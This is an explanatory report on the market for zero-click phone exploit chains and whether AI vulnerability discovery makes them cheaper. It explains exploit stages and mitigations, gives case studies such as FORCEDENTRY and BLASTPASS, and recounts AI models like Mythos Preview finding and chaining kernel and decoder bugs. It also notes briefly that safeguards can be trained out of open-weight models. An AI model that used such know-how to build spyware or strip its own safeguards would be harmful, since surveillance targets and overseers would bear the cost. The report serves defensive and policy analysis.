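# AI vulnerability discovery and the price of zero-click phone exploits

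## How zero-click exploit chains work and who pays for them

A zero-click exploit chain is a sequence of software attacks that takes over a phone without any action by its owner. The attacker sends a message or places a call, the phone processes the incoming data automatically, and the attacker can then read messages, copy pictures and switch on the microphone. Governments use these chains for surveillance, and many buy them from commercial spyware vendors. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. In September 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto that examines hacked phones, reported a Pegasus infection on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* that the phone was infected through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, in December 2025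 and January 2026. The owner would have seen nothing on the screen, and the investigation began only because Apple had sent a warning.

Every chain relies on flaws in the phone's software, and language models can now search code for such flaws. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of flaws that attackers used before a patch existed, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) expected attackers to use AI in 2026 to find flaws and develop attacks faster. Whether that makes a phone chain cheaper depends on how much of its cost comes from finding flaws, and on whether sellers pass the savings on to buyers.

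### From vulnerability to chain

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets an attacker gain access or do something the system should forbid. Many are arithmetic errors. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a report on the spyware trade, gives the example of a program that has room for only two digits, so when it adds 1 to 99, it stores 00. If the program then uses that number to decide how much memory to set aside, it sets aside too little, and the data it writes there overwrites whatever is stored next to it. An exploit is a technique for using a vulnerability to gain access.

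One exploit is seldom enough on a modern phone because the operating system keeps each app in a sandbox, which blocks it from reaching other apps' data. A downloaded game, for example, cannot read text messages unless the owner agrees. Spyware needs to read everything, and asking for permission would reveal it, so the attacker links several exploits into a chain.

The chain begins with remote code execution. The phone receives data crafted to trigger a vulnerability in the program that reads it, and that program runs the attacker's instructions. The program is still confined to a sandbox, so the next exploit, a sandbox escape, attacks a more privileged part of the system that the program can communicate with. Local privilege escalation then gives the attacker control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and hardware and enforces the limits on everything else.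 The attacker can then install spyware that reads any app's data. Making the spyware survive a restart, known as persistence, takes further work, and many customers do without it. According to Google, they plan to reinfect the phone when they need to, because spyware that stays on a device is easier to detect.

In 2021, Citizen Lab captured the opening stages of such a chain from an attack on a Saudi activist and named them FORCEDENTRY. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google Project Zero, a team that studies zero-day vulnerabilities, ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen. It arrived over iMessage as a PDF with a GIF's file name and ran its code in the process that prepares GIFs for display. It then escaped the sandbox through a logic flaw in another system process. Investigators recovered only these two exploits, but at least one more must have followed to give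 Pegasus full control.

The number of exploits a chain needs depends on the route and the phone. RCS Lab, an Italian vendor, got victims to install a fake app that appeared to come from their phone company. The app was already running the vendor's code, so one privilege escalation was enough to collect personal data. Charrier and colleagues counted several chains in 2025 with three or more vulnerabilities, and attributed the growth partly to better defences on phones. Google Project Zero, however, built a zero-click chain against a Pixel 9 from only two vulnerabilities.

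### Zero-click, one-click, zero-day and n-day

A one-click attack needs the victim to do something, usually tap a link, and a wary target may ignore even a well-made lure. A zero-click attack removes that uncertainty because it needs no action from the victim. The term is sometimes used loosely. In October 2026, Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, applied it to an operation in which Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising firm, delivered spyware through targeted ads to at least 45 journalists at Al Jazeera. Parker (2026), in *Half-Click Attacks*, written for the phone security company iVerify, prefers "half-click" for such cases because the victim has to at least open an app or page that shows ads. The distinction matters for price because an attack through an ad typically targets the code that displays web pages, while an attack through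 a message targets the code that reads messages. The price of an exploit for one is a poor guide to the price of an exploit for the other.

The terms zero-day and n-day describe the status of a vulnerability, regardless of how the exploit is delivered. A zero-day has no patch because the maker does not know about it or has not yet fixed it. An n-day is already public or patched but still works against phones that have not been updated. The Serbian infection seems to have used a zero-click exploit for an n-day. Citizen Lab believed that Apple had fixed the vulnerability in iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025, about eight months before the infection.

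Sometimes the phone maker causes the delay. In December 2022 Google's analysts found a one-click chain from Variston, a Spanish vendor, aimed at Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates. It used six vulnerabilities, two of which already had patches. Google had fixed one in Chrome four months before, and the chip designer Arm had fixed the other almost a year before. Samsung had not yet added these fixes to its own browser and firmware, so attackers could still exploit both vulnerabilities, even on up-to-date phones. Vendors that can use old vulnerabilities in a chain need to find fewer new ones.

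### Why attacks come through messages, media and calls

Few parts of a phone accept data from a stranger and act on it immediately. Silvanovich (2019), also of Project Zero, examined those on the iPhone: text and picture messages, visual voicemail, email and iMessage. She reported ten vulnerabilities, most of them in iMessage. The problems were mostly in iMessage's parsers, the routines that read an incoming message to work out what it contains. To show a short notification, the phone rebuilt complex data objects from the message, and the code that did this could load object types from across the system that nobody had meant to expose to strangers. Silvanovich concluded that most of this exposed code was not used normally and did not benefit users.

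Media decoders, which turn compressed files into pictures or sound, have the same weakness on a larger scale. Apple wanted animated pictures in iMessage to loop forever, so the phone rewrote each one before displaying it. Beer and Groß found that this exposed more than 20 image formats, and probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code, to anyone who knew the target's phone number. A newer feature in Google's messaging app transcribes audio attachments, which requires decoding them before the user opens the message. As a result, Google Project Zero observed, audio decoders on most Android phones are now open to zero-click attack.

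Calls are exposed for a similar reason, as a phone must process some data from the caller before anyone answers. In 2019, NSO attacked more than a thousand WhatsApp users through the app's calling system, according to Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025).

Phone makers respond by fixing individual bugs and by adding mitigations, defences that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. With iOS 14, Apple introduced BlastDoor, a tightly restricted sandbox for processing incoming messages. FORCEDENTRY got around it because the code for animated pictures ran in a different, less restricted sandbox. Apple then moved that code into BlastDoor, which broke the chain. Other mitigations are built into the hardware, such as Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which stops a program that tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. Such a mitigation can break exploits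 for bugs the maker doesn't know about.

### How fuzzing and language models find bugs

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer typically starts from valid files or messages, changes them slightly, and keeps the variants that reach code it has not yet run. It does not need the source code, although having it makes it easier to add checks that catch memory errors as they happen. It does need a way to run the target thousands of times, and setting that up on a closed phone can take most of the effort. Silvanovich found a text-message simulator inside iOS, wrote a missing library to make it work, and set up a fake mail server that gave malformed answers to the phone's voicemail requests. This work uncovered one vulnerability. Fuzzing ordinary text and picture messages found none, and many of the iMessage bugs were found by reading code.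 A fuzzer also finds bugs only in the components it is run on. Google Project Zero believed that the fuzzing of Google's own Pixel phones left out the Dolby audio decoder in which its researchers found a zero-click bug, and doubted that fuzzing would have caught the bug anyway.

A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code, works more like the human reader. It reads part of the program, picks out places where an assumption might fail (such as a length that nobody checks, or memory that the program uses after releasing it) and proposes an input that would trigger the fault. In more capable set-ups, the model works as an agent, with tools to search the code, run the program, study the result and try again. The model works best with source code. Without it, the model depends on a decompiler, which reconstructs a rough version of the code from the finished binary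 and usually loses the names and comments that would explain it. Confirmation matters even more than in fuzzing, because a fuzzer's report starts from an actual failure, while a model can describe a convincing bug that does not exist. Someone has to run the target or check the reasoning. But a model can also find errors of logic that never cause a crash.

Both methods are more usable on a closed-source phone than they seem, because its software can include public code. The FORCEDENTRY bug was in Apple's PDF reader. Most of that reader appears to be proprietary, but the faulty part came from Xpdf, whose source anyone can download.

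### Bug, exploit, chain and access

People often use "phone exploit" to mean any of four different things. The least of these is a bug. Of the flaws Silvanovich reported, one was very likely impossible to exploit, and another could only crash the current version of iOS because Apple had changed the surrounding code, apparently for reasons unrelated to security.

Writing an exploit for even a single stage takes much more than finding a bug. In 2023 Citizen Lab discovered BLASTPASS, another NSO chain against iMessage, which relied on a bug in the WebP image format. Within weeks Ben Hawkes, a former head of Google Project Zero, had published a detailed explanation of the bug, and by November a group called Dark Navy had released a working demonstration against the Chrome browser. But neither could explain how NSO had made it work on a phone in a single attempt with no click, according to Project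 Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025). The bug gave an attacker very little control over memory, and the method was almost impossible to guess without samples of the attack.

A full chain adds the remaining stages and has to work on the phones that targets carry. RCS Lab's fake iPhone app contained six different privilege escalation exploits to cover different models. Four of them relied on n-days that already had published exploits.

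Maintained access includes more than an exploit chain, because the seller has to keep it working after patches. Intellexa, a group of spyware firms, offered it for €8 million in a leaked proposal. According to Google, the price covered a one-click chain for iPhones and Android phones, spyware running on ten devices at a time, up to 100 infections in total, and one year of maintenance, in which Intellexa would replace any exploit that a patch had disabled. Targeting phones with SIM cards from five more countries cost another €1.2 million, and persistence cost another €3 million. The €8 million is not directly comparable to the price of a single chain, which is only one part of the year's service.

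### Who buys, who sells, and what a price measures

Researchers who find vulnerabilities and write exploits can report a bug to the software's maker, often for a reward called a bounty, or sell it for use in attacks, either to a broker or directly to a spyware vendor. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, and some advertise list prices running into millions of dollars. Spyware vendors employ their own researchers and buy the exploits they lack. They bundle the exploit chain with spyware and the servers that control it, and sell the package to a government customer, which chooses the targets. In early 2024 Google was tracking about 40 such vendors, most of them far less known than NSO. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups, the first time this had happened since Google began counting. The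 count covers only attacks that somebody detected and could attribute.

Published figures for exploit chains often blur build cost, price and value. Build cost is the labour, computing and testing that go into one working chain. Price is what a buyer pays for it, and value is what the access is worth to that buyer, which depends on the target and on the other ways of getting the same information. Apple writes of exploit chains that "cost millions of dollars" without making clear whether that means to build or to buy. According to Meta, NSO had to admit in court that it spends tens of millions of dollars a year developing ways to install its spyware. That is a cost, but it covers many methods and isn't broken down by chain. On value, NSO executives acknowledged at the same trial that Pegasus's financial worth depended on zero-click delivery, according to Swift (2025), in *WhatsApp lawyers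 press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware*.

An exploit chain's price can differ widely from its build cost because a vendor can sell the same chain many times. Google's analysts concluded that Intellexa had packaged five zero-days together and sold them to at least eight governments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor spends €3 million on a chain and sells access to five agencies at €2 million each, though one would have paid €10 million because its target never taps a link. If AI cut the build cost to €1 million, the vendor's profit would rise from €7 million to €9 million. The agencies would keep paying €2 million until a rival offered an equivalent chain for less or they could build one themselves.

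## Three views of what AI does to the cost of hacking phones

The large saving in the example of a vendor whose build cost falls from €3 million to €1 million was only an assumption. People who find, sell and defend against exploits disagree about whether AI saves nearly that much, and about how a saving would affect the cost of getting into a phone and staying there. Their arguments fall into three groups. The cheaper-chains view is that AI now does most of the skilled work, so exploit chains cost less and more groups can build them. The scarce-craft view is that finding bugs was never what made chains expensive, and that the rest of the work is as hard as ever. The shorter-lives view is that many people searching with the same tools soon find the same bugs, so each bug stays secret for less time and buyers have to replace their exploits sooner. Most of the people making these arguments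 also sell something, usually something that fits their argument.

### Cheaper chains

Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) states this view most plainly. WeWorm is a demonstration worm, built by the security research company Calif, that spreads between phones through WeChat calls nobody has to answer. Calif wrote that AI can already do most of the work on such a project, while Calif's team judged what to target and how to test it safely. Well-funded attackers have long had these abilities, and Calif thinks the new danger is that less skilled attackers are acquiring them.

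This makes chains cheaper only if skilled labour was what made them expensive. In *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, written for iVerify, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki describe a very small labour market. The people who can build an iOS chain work for Apple, for offensive firms and government agencies, or for defensive companies, and they are few, very expensive, or both. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, a think-tank commentary from May 2026, argues that the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities has to some extent kept the spyware industry in check, especially on the iPhone, where only a handful of vendors can retain the necessary talent.

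The next premise is that models can replace much of that talent, and for more than finding bugs. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, emphasizes what models do with flaws more than how many they find. The latest models can link findings across several steps, reason about how an application is supposed to behave, and work out attack routes that used to require a specialist. An agent that fails most of the time can still find more than a human expert because it makes thousands of attempts an hour.

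The models must also be affordable to run and available to the people who would use them. According to CERT-EU, each new generation has cut the cost of equivalent analysis roughly tenfold. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with closed ones, and users can remove their safeguards with further training. CERT-EU expects closed models to stay ahead longer in the deepest exploit-building skills, but thinks the other skills will spread soon enough to matter for defenders. It compares this to the spreadsheet, which let people who were not accountants do accounts.

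If all this holds, existing spyware vendors would spend less. The Atlantic Council also expects moderately skilled vendors to expand and new ones to enter, since they would need less capital. Some governments might build their own tools and stop buying, which would shrink the vendors' market. Sanctions would also do less damage, because vendors would have less money to recover and so would be harder to make unprofitable.

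The argument is strongest for software in general. CERT-EU is mainly concerned with systems exposed to the internet, and the weaknesses it expects AI to find automatically are mostly injection flaws, misconfigured servers, weak authentication, known but unpatched bugs and the like. A zero-click chain against an up-to-date phone needs different kinds of weaknesses. CERT-EU also says that attackers need only one working exploit and don't have to worry about quality control. That fairly describes a criminal who scans thousands of servers and breaks into any that are vulnerable, but it fits a government agency badly, because the agency has to get into one particular phone and a failed attempt may alert its owner.

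Calif sells offensive security research to customers who want to defend themselves, so it benefits when they believe that AI-assisted attacks are close. It does not appear to gain from high exploit prices, since it refuses to sell an iPhone chain. Calif's Bruce Dang explained that refusal on the podcast Security Conversations in November 2026. In the same episode, he discussed why iPhones are still hard to hack and why verification, the checking of what a model reports, has become the bottleneck. Calif also has expert staff. It has announced hiring Dion Blazakis, who had just left "the fruit company" (apparently Apple), and Stefan Esser. What such experts achieve with AI is good evidence of what other experts could do with it, but the claim about less skilled attackers requires a further inference. CERT-EU and the Atlantic Council have no security product to sell, but neither offers phone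 exploits of its own as evidence.

### Scarce craft

Mark Dowd, who works in the exploit trade, has argued for this view for years. He co-founded Azimuth Security, which set out to advise software makers and became a serious seller of exploits, according to Risky Business' *Mark Dowd on the 0day market and future of exceptional access* (2021). Its main customers were agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He now runs Vigilant Labs, which is in a similar business. He made the argument in a 2023 talk at BlueHat, a Microsoft security conference, and again in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), a podcast interview.

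Dowd starts from the effect the buyer wants, such as getting a target's messages silently, quickly and reliably on many kinds of phone. This takes a chain of exploits, which fails if any part is missing. Each new sandbox or kernel protection adds a part, so a seller may have to keep five working where three used to be enough. The other parts keep some value when one fails, and some firms sell only parts. But parts are hard to join because exploits are fragile, and one may leave the phone in a state that the next cannot use.

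Exploits also have to be reliable. Researchers often publish exploits that work on a couple of phones whose exact software versions they know. Dowd told Security Cryptography Whatever that making such an exploit succeed more than 95 per cent of the time on a wide range of phones is often the bulk of the work. This is harder for zero-click attacks, because an attacker who sends a message usually gets no feedback from the phone, while one who gets in through a browser can steer its JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages.

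Dowd's example is Stagefright, a set of flaws in Android's media library that made headlines in 2015 because nearly every Android phone had them. Some of the best public researchers worked on the flaws for a long time without producing a stealthy, dependable attack by picture message, although commentators had assumed they were worth a fortune. Dowd recalled one attempt that needed around 2,000 messages and worked on some phones. He suspected that somebody could do better today with newer techniques, so part of the obstacle was missing know-how, which an AI model might supply.

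A finished exploit chain also needs maintenance. Some software updates don't affect it, while others force the seller to rewrite much of it. The seller is usually expected to adapt the exploit to a tightened memory allocator (the code that assigns memory to programs) as part of the deal, but a new layer of kernel protection counts as new research. Exploit writers tend to use their best technique in everything they build, so one change by the phone maker can disable all their exploits. Dowd gave this as a reason agencies do not hoard dozens of exploits for the same program.

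The premise most relevant to AI is secrecy. According to Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, turning a bug into a working iOS exploit relies on techniques that a handful of firms keep to themselves. These techniques bypass mitigations, control memory and escape the sandbox, and a model trained on public text has not learned them. But Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki qualify this with "for now". In 2026 two complete iOS exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword, leaked to the public, and models can learn from the private techniques they contain.

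Even so, experts may gain the most from AI. Ellis's *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) paraphrases an interview from that year in which Dowd called AI a force multiplier for people who already know a platform well. A model's suggestions about where a program might be weak all sound plausible, but an experienced researcher knows which to discard. According to the episode notes for an interview he gave in April 2026 (Security Conversations, *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales*, 2026), Dowd doubts that "Mark Dowd in a box" is quite as great a threat as the hype suggests.

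Dowd predicted from these premises that fewer people would have a full chain and that its price would pass $10 million. Smaller agencies would have to find more money, share with a richer partner, or settle for less, perhaps n-days or an attack that copies a single file without controlling the phone. He first made this prediction in about 2018, before language models could do any of the work, and he based it on mitigations. It is therefore little evidence by itself of what AI will do. AI would overturn the prediction only if models cut the cost of getting past mitigations faster than phone makers add them. Dowd also has an interest in the claim, because he sells the kind of work he describes as scarce.

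*The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by AISLE's Ondrej Vlcek, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Vlcek accepts that AI has made it easy to find shallow bugs, especially in code that nobody had examined closely, and to reproduce exploits for bugs already disclosed. But a vulnerability is valuable because few people know about it, so bugs that anyone can find with a simple request to a public model are worth almost nothing. Nearly all the value lies in the few bugs that common tools miss, and as those tools improve, they find more bugs but still miss some. By this argument, the rare bugs that an iPhone exploit chain needs keep or gain value even as shallow bugs lose it.

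Dowd thinks the scarce work is mostly the engineering that follows discovery, while Vlcek thinks it is finding the difficult bugs. Vlcek rejects the idea that the valuable work has moved away from discovery. A much better bug-finding model would threaten the scarcity Vlcek describes before the scarcity Dowd describes. Vlcek's position suits AISLE, which sells AI bug finding and advertises that it finds what other systems overlook. If discovery were a commodity, customers would have little reason to pay AISLE for it.

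His main evidence is that brokers have raised their top offers during the same years that automated bug finding improved. He reasons that if discovery had become a commodity, extra supply would have pushed the offers down. But offers could have risen despite extra supply if demand grew faster. Phone makers also added mitigations throughout the period, which is Dowd's explanation for the higher prices.

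### Shorter lives

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, a pre-AI paper by a researcher who had twice tried to sell zero-day exploits, warned that a vulnerability's value can drop from extremely high to almost zero in an instant. The information is worth money only while few people have it.

AI matters here because it affects how many people search for bugs and how similar their tools are. Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, argues that a flaw somebody might once have held for months could now turn up in another party's search much sooner. Vlcek makes the same point when he describes researchers, defenders and attackers as drawing on one shared brain. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, develops the argument furthest, saying that collision, when a second party independently discovers the same bug, limits everything else in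 the market because nobody can sensibly pay to maintain an exploit they cannot keep private.

An exploit can survive a collision if the second finder is another attacker who keeps quiet, because both can keep using the bug, at least until one of them is caught. The argument therefore holds only if many of the new finders are defenders who report what they find, and if phone makers fix those bugs promptly. Ellis paraphrases Dowd as saying that the makers have the same technology as everyone else and, generally, far more computing power. They can also use that technology to rewrite whole blocks of vulnerable code, a job that used to take two years. Like a mitigation, a rewrite can break exploits for bugs the makers have never found.

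Dowd had described the same trend before AI was a large part of it. By 2024, he said, investigators were catching more exploits in use and mitigations were arriving more often, so agencies were paying more for exploits that gave them less, and for a shorter time. Intelligence customers had also begun to care more about exclusivity, because another buyer's carelessness could expose an exploit they had paid for. Exclusivity itself raises the price, because a customer that insists on having a chain to itself has to cover the whole build cost, which Intellexa could spread over eight governments.

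An exploit chain that costs half as much to build but lasts only a quarter as long doubles the cost of each month of access. Geenens adds that owners who might once have saved an exploit for an important target would have reason to use it sooner, before someone else finds and reports the bug.

The weakest premise is that rare bugs will follow the same pattern as ordinary ones. Ellis grants that there is no reliable public estimate of collisions among the exploit chains that governments hold, and that collisions may be rising faster at the bottom of the market than at the top. A chain that combines several obscure bugs with a new technique is harder to stumble on than a common coding mistake. Vlcek also reports that different analysis systems, run on the same code, produced lists of findings that barely overlapped. This is consistent with his "shared brain" argument, which is about simple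 use of a public model, but it suggests that a spyware vendor with its own tools could still find bugs that others miss.

The cost also depends heavily on how many exploitable bugs a phone has. If there are few, two good searchers will often find the same ones, and each patch makes the next chain harder to build. Patching hardly reduces the supply if there are a great many, and searchers will seldom find the same bugs. CERT-EU calls every fixed vulnerability a door permanently closed. Vlcek agrees that the number is finite but thinks the industry is nowhere near the end of it.

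Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki suggest that attackers whose targets update late could wait until Apple patches a bug that somebody has already used in attacks, then have a model help them build an exploit for phones without the update. The earlier attacks prove that the bug is exploitable, which saves much of the searching. Access could therefore become cheaper for these attackers even as zero-days stop working sooner.

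This view also has supporters with a commercial interest in it. Geenens works for Radware, a security vendor, and ends by recommending automated protections that do not depend on knowing the vulnerability in advance. iVerify sells phone attack detection, which customers need more if attacks become common. Joel Todoroff, a former US national security official, discussed exploit shelf life and rising costs for attackers on Security Conversations in October 2026. He has founded a company that builds AI for the reconnaissance stage before an attack, which governments would have more reason to buy if exploits became more expensive.

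### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Calif and CERT-EU write about the effort of finding and exploiting flaws, and neither claims that the price of phone chains has fallen. Vlcek writes about what buyers offer for the rarest finds, and Geenens about how long a secret lasts. Put side by side, the views lead to these expectations:

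| | Cheaper chains | Scarce craft | Shorter lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug | Much cheaper | Cheaper for shallow bugs only | Cheaper for everyone, defenders included |
| Building a full chain | Much cheaper | Little cheaper, or dearer as mitigations accumulate | Possibly cheaper |
| Price of a chain | Falls if new sellers compete | Holds or rises | Could go either way |
| A year of access | Cheaper | Dearer, because of upkeep | Possibly dearer, even if each chain costs less |

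Some of these views can be true together. AI could halve the labour an expert team needs to build an exploit chain, while a shortage of rival sellers keeps the price the same. If the chain also lasted half as long, the customer would pay more each year. Calif itself accepts part of the argument that exploits will have shorter lives, since it believes AI will let defenders find and fix bugs fast enough to gain an advantage over attackers.

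Ellis holds parts of all three views. He argues that finding bugs is getting cheaper while turning them into a working chain is getting more expensive, and that this is splitting the market. A few vendors sell full chains to governments for millions, many police forces buy simple tools for unlocking phones, and the middle of the market is shrinking. If he is right, an average price for hacking a phone would hide opposing trends.

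The cheaper-chains and scarce-craft views conflict over whether AI can build a full chain on its own. In a comment thread on Calif's blog, a reader dismissed as "snake oil" the idea that AI would soon produce full iOS and Chrome chains without human researchers. A reply told the reader not to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Yet the sceptic also reported using AI for exploit maintenance and for reverse engineering, or working out how a program operates without its source code. Dowd considers maintenance one of the largest costs. So AI could save a great deal of money on chains without building one alone, and the savings would go to teams that already have the skill.

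### The questions that divide them

1. Does AI find the bugs that zero-click chains need? The cheaper-chains view fails at its first step if models find mainly shallow flaws in neglected software. Vlcek's version of scarce craft is in trouble if public models regularly find the deep ones.

2. How much labour does AI save between the bug and the working chain? If finding bugs took a fifth of the work, making it free would cut the cost by only a fifth. A larger saving has to come from bypassing mitigations, joining the stages, making them reliable and keeping them working. It also matters whether newcomers get the saving or only experts.

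3. Do savings reach prices? That depends on whether new sellers enter the market, and a working chain may not be enough to become one. Ellis paraphrases Dowd as saying that his earlier company did hardly any selling and took new customers only on the word of existing ones it trusted. Changes in the bounties that phone makers offer could also affect how many researchers sell to brokers at all.

4. Do shorter lifespans cancel the savings? If AI halves the cost of a chain, the chain must still last at least half as long as before, or each month of access will cost more. The answer turns on collisions among the rarest bugs, on how quickly makers ship patches and mitigations, and on whether the target installs them.

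## Whether AI finds the bugs that zero-click chains need

AI systems now find serious bugs in the kinds of code that phone attackers target, including software that people have audited and fuzzed for decades. The public results are strongest for browser engines and kernels, which matter for one-click attacks and for the later stages of a chain. There is much less public evidence that AI finds bugs for the first stage of a zero-click attack, and Calif's WeWorm is the main exception.

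A bug is useful for that first stage only if a stranger can reach it and use it to do more than cause a crash, despite the phone's mitigations. A thousand bugs found by a search may include none that qualify, so the count means little until someone sorts them by target and effect.

### Media decoders and image parsers

The most detailed account of an AI bug search comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe tests of a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. A file that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5.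 Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read it, ran the program to check suspected bugs and reported what they found. A final copy filtered out bugs that were real but trivial.

One target was FFmpeg, a library used by nearly every major service that handles video and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. The model found a 16-year-old bug in its decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg records which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The number 65,535 means "no slice here". An ordinary frame has a handful of slices, so no real slice normally gets that number. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets that number, and the decoder treats an empty position as a real one and writes outside its memory.

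This bug would be of little use to a phone attacker because it allows only a few bytes to be written out of place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The wider search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found other important bugs, some of them in the decoders for H.264 and two newer formats, H.265 and AV1. Carlini and colleagues do not say how exploitable those were. A phone may also use a decoder other than FFmpeg when it receives a message.

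Apple's iOS 26.6 update of July 2026 fixed 87 CVEs (publicly numbered vulnerabilities), according to 9to5Mac's *Apple fixes over 75 security issues with your iPhone*. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) lists ten fixes in ImageIO, CoreAudio and CoreMedia, the components that open pictures, sound and video. One of these ten bugs could let a crafted image run an attacker's code, which is how a zero-click chain begins. Apple credits an anonymous researcher for that bug and names no AI tool for any of the ten.

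Some of the finders may still have used AI. In the same notes, Apple credits Calif's staff with four kernel CVEs and doesn't mention AI, although Calif has published several accounts of using AI on Apple software. Three weeks later, Apple fixed almost 30 more vulnerabilities across iPhone and Mac, including another image bug that could allow code execution. MacRumors' *iOS 26.6.1 and macOS Tahoe 26.6.2 Fix Nearly 30 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this Apple's third security release in three weeks and attributes the pace to AI finding bugs faster than Apple can fix them on its usual schedule.

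### Browser engines, kernels and firmware

Apple does name an AI tool for five of the 87 CVEs:

| Component | AI tool credited | Effect, according to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| WebKit, Safari's browser engine | Claude | A web page can crash Safari |
| WebKit | GLM, from the Chinese company Z.AI | A web page can crash Safari |
| Kernel | Xint Code | An app can crash the phone |
| Kernel | XGPT, from the security firm ThreatBook | An app can crash the phone or corrupt kernel memory |
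| Libnotify, a system library | XGPT | An attacker can crash an app |

All five are memory errors, which a skilled attacker can sometimes use to do more than cause a crash. The kernel bug credited to XGPT looks the most useful for the last stage of a chain. But Apple credits nine other people or teams with the same bug, so anyone hoping to sell it would have struggled to keep it secret. Apple credits nobody else with the Claude bug or the Xint Code bug.

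9to5Mac's *Security Bite* (2026), a column on Apple security, found more credits for Claude, Codex and similar tools in the 26.6 updates than in any earlier Apple release. It argues that these tools are best at finding shallow bugs, such as sandbox escapes and ways around the Mac's privacy permissions, while deep exploit chains still require expertise. The five iPhone credits only partly fit that description, since none is for a sandbox escape or a permission bypass.

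Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in every major browser and operating system. In the Linux kernel, which Android also uses, it found many bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. It did much better with bugs that require existing access to the machine, which are the kind an attacker needs at the end of a chain on a phone. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four of these bugs to take full control of the machine.

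Carlini and colleagues describe in detail one complete remote takeover of a server running the FreeBSD operating system. The bug was 17 years old, and none of the defences that would normally have stopped an attack happened to apply to that piece of code. An attacker can't count on finding similarly unprotected code on a current iPhone.

They also report firmware vulnerabilities that let them root smartphones (take full control of them). This is their most direct evidence about phones, but they do not name the phones or say whether an attacker would need to hold one, because the makers had not yet patched the bugs. The tests date from April 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has already mentioned a successor, Mythos 5, so today's AI models probably find more vulnerabilities.

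### What fuzzers miss

Most fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code, so they can miss a bug in code that ordinary inputs already reach if only one exact value triggers it. In the case of the FFmpeg bug, any normal video runs the faulty comparison, but the fuzzer gets no signal that adding another thousand slices brings the input closer to causing a failure. A model can read the comparison and work out which number would break it.

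Mythos Preview found a subtler example in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The 27-year-old bug was in the code that tracks which network data has arrived. The code lacked a check, which looked harmless. It also had a second mistake that seemed impossible to trigger, because a number would have to be both lower and higher than the numbers it was compared with. But the missing check allowed a number so extreme that the arithmetic overflowed and both comparisons came out true, which let an attacker crash the machine remotely.

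Fuzzing also misses code that nobody chose to fuzz, apparently including the Pixel's Dolby decoder. Models are cheap enough to run on nearly every important file, including files that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them. For example, CERT-EU writes that AISLE's system found all 12 vulnerabilities disclosed with the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a very closely examined encryption library.

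Logic flaws, like the one FORCEDENTRY used to escape its sandbox, are also hard for fuzzers to find because they rarely cause a crash. Mythos Preview found many such flaws, including some that allowed logging in without a password, because it could compare what a function was meant to do with what it did.

A fuzzer may find a bug but understate its danger. In November 2024 Syzkaller, a kernel fuzzer, reported a Linux bug as an illegal read, because its checking tool flags the first forbidden access. The same faulty calculation then changed memory, which is much more dangerous.

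The best measure of what models add comes from a test on about a thousand open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, a public service that fuzzes important software. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters these programs and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (mildest) to 5. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5, where the attacker controls what the program does next. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, produced only one crash above grade 2. The ten grade 5 crashes are striking because fuzzers already test this software, but they make up less than 2 per cent of Mythos Preview's total.

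### Checking a bug on a phone

Most of these results depend on having the source code and a program that the model can run as often as needed. Anthropic also used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects forbidden memory accesses as a program runs, which helps separate real memory bugs from false reports. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

Mythos Preview can look for bugs in closed phone software by searching reconstructed source code and checking possible bugs against the original binary, which is how it found the smartphone firmware bugs. Running the code is often the bigger problem, as in Silvanovich's tests of text messages and voicemail. If an artificial test environment behaves differently from the phone, researchers may miss real crashes or see ones that wouldn't happen on a phone.

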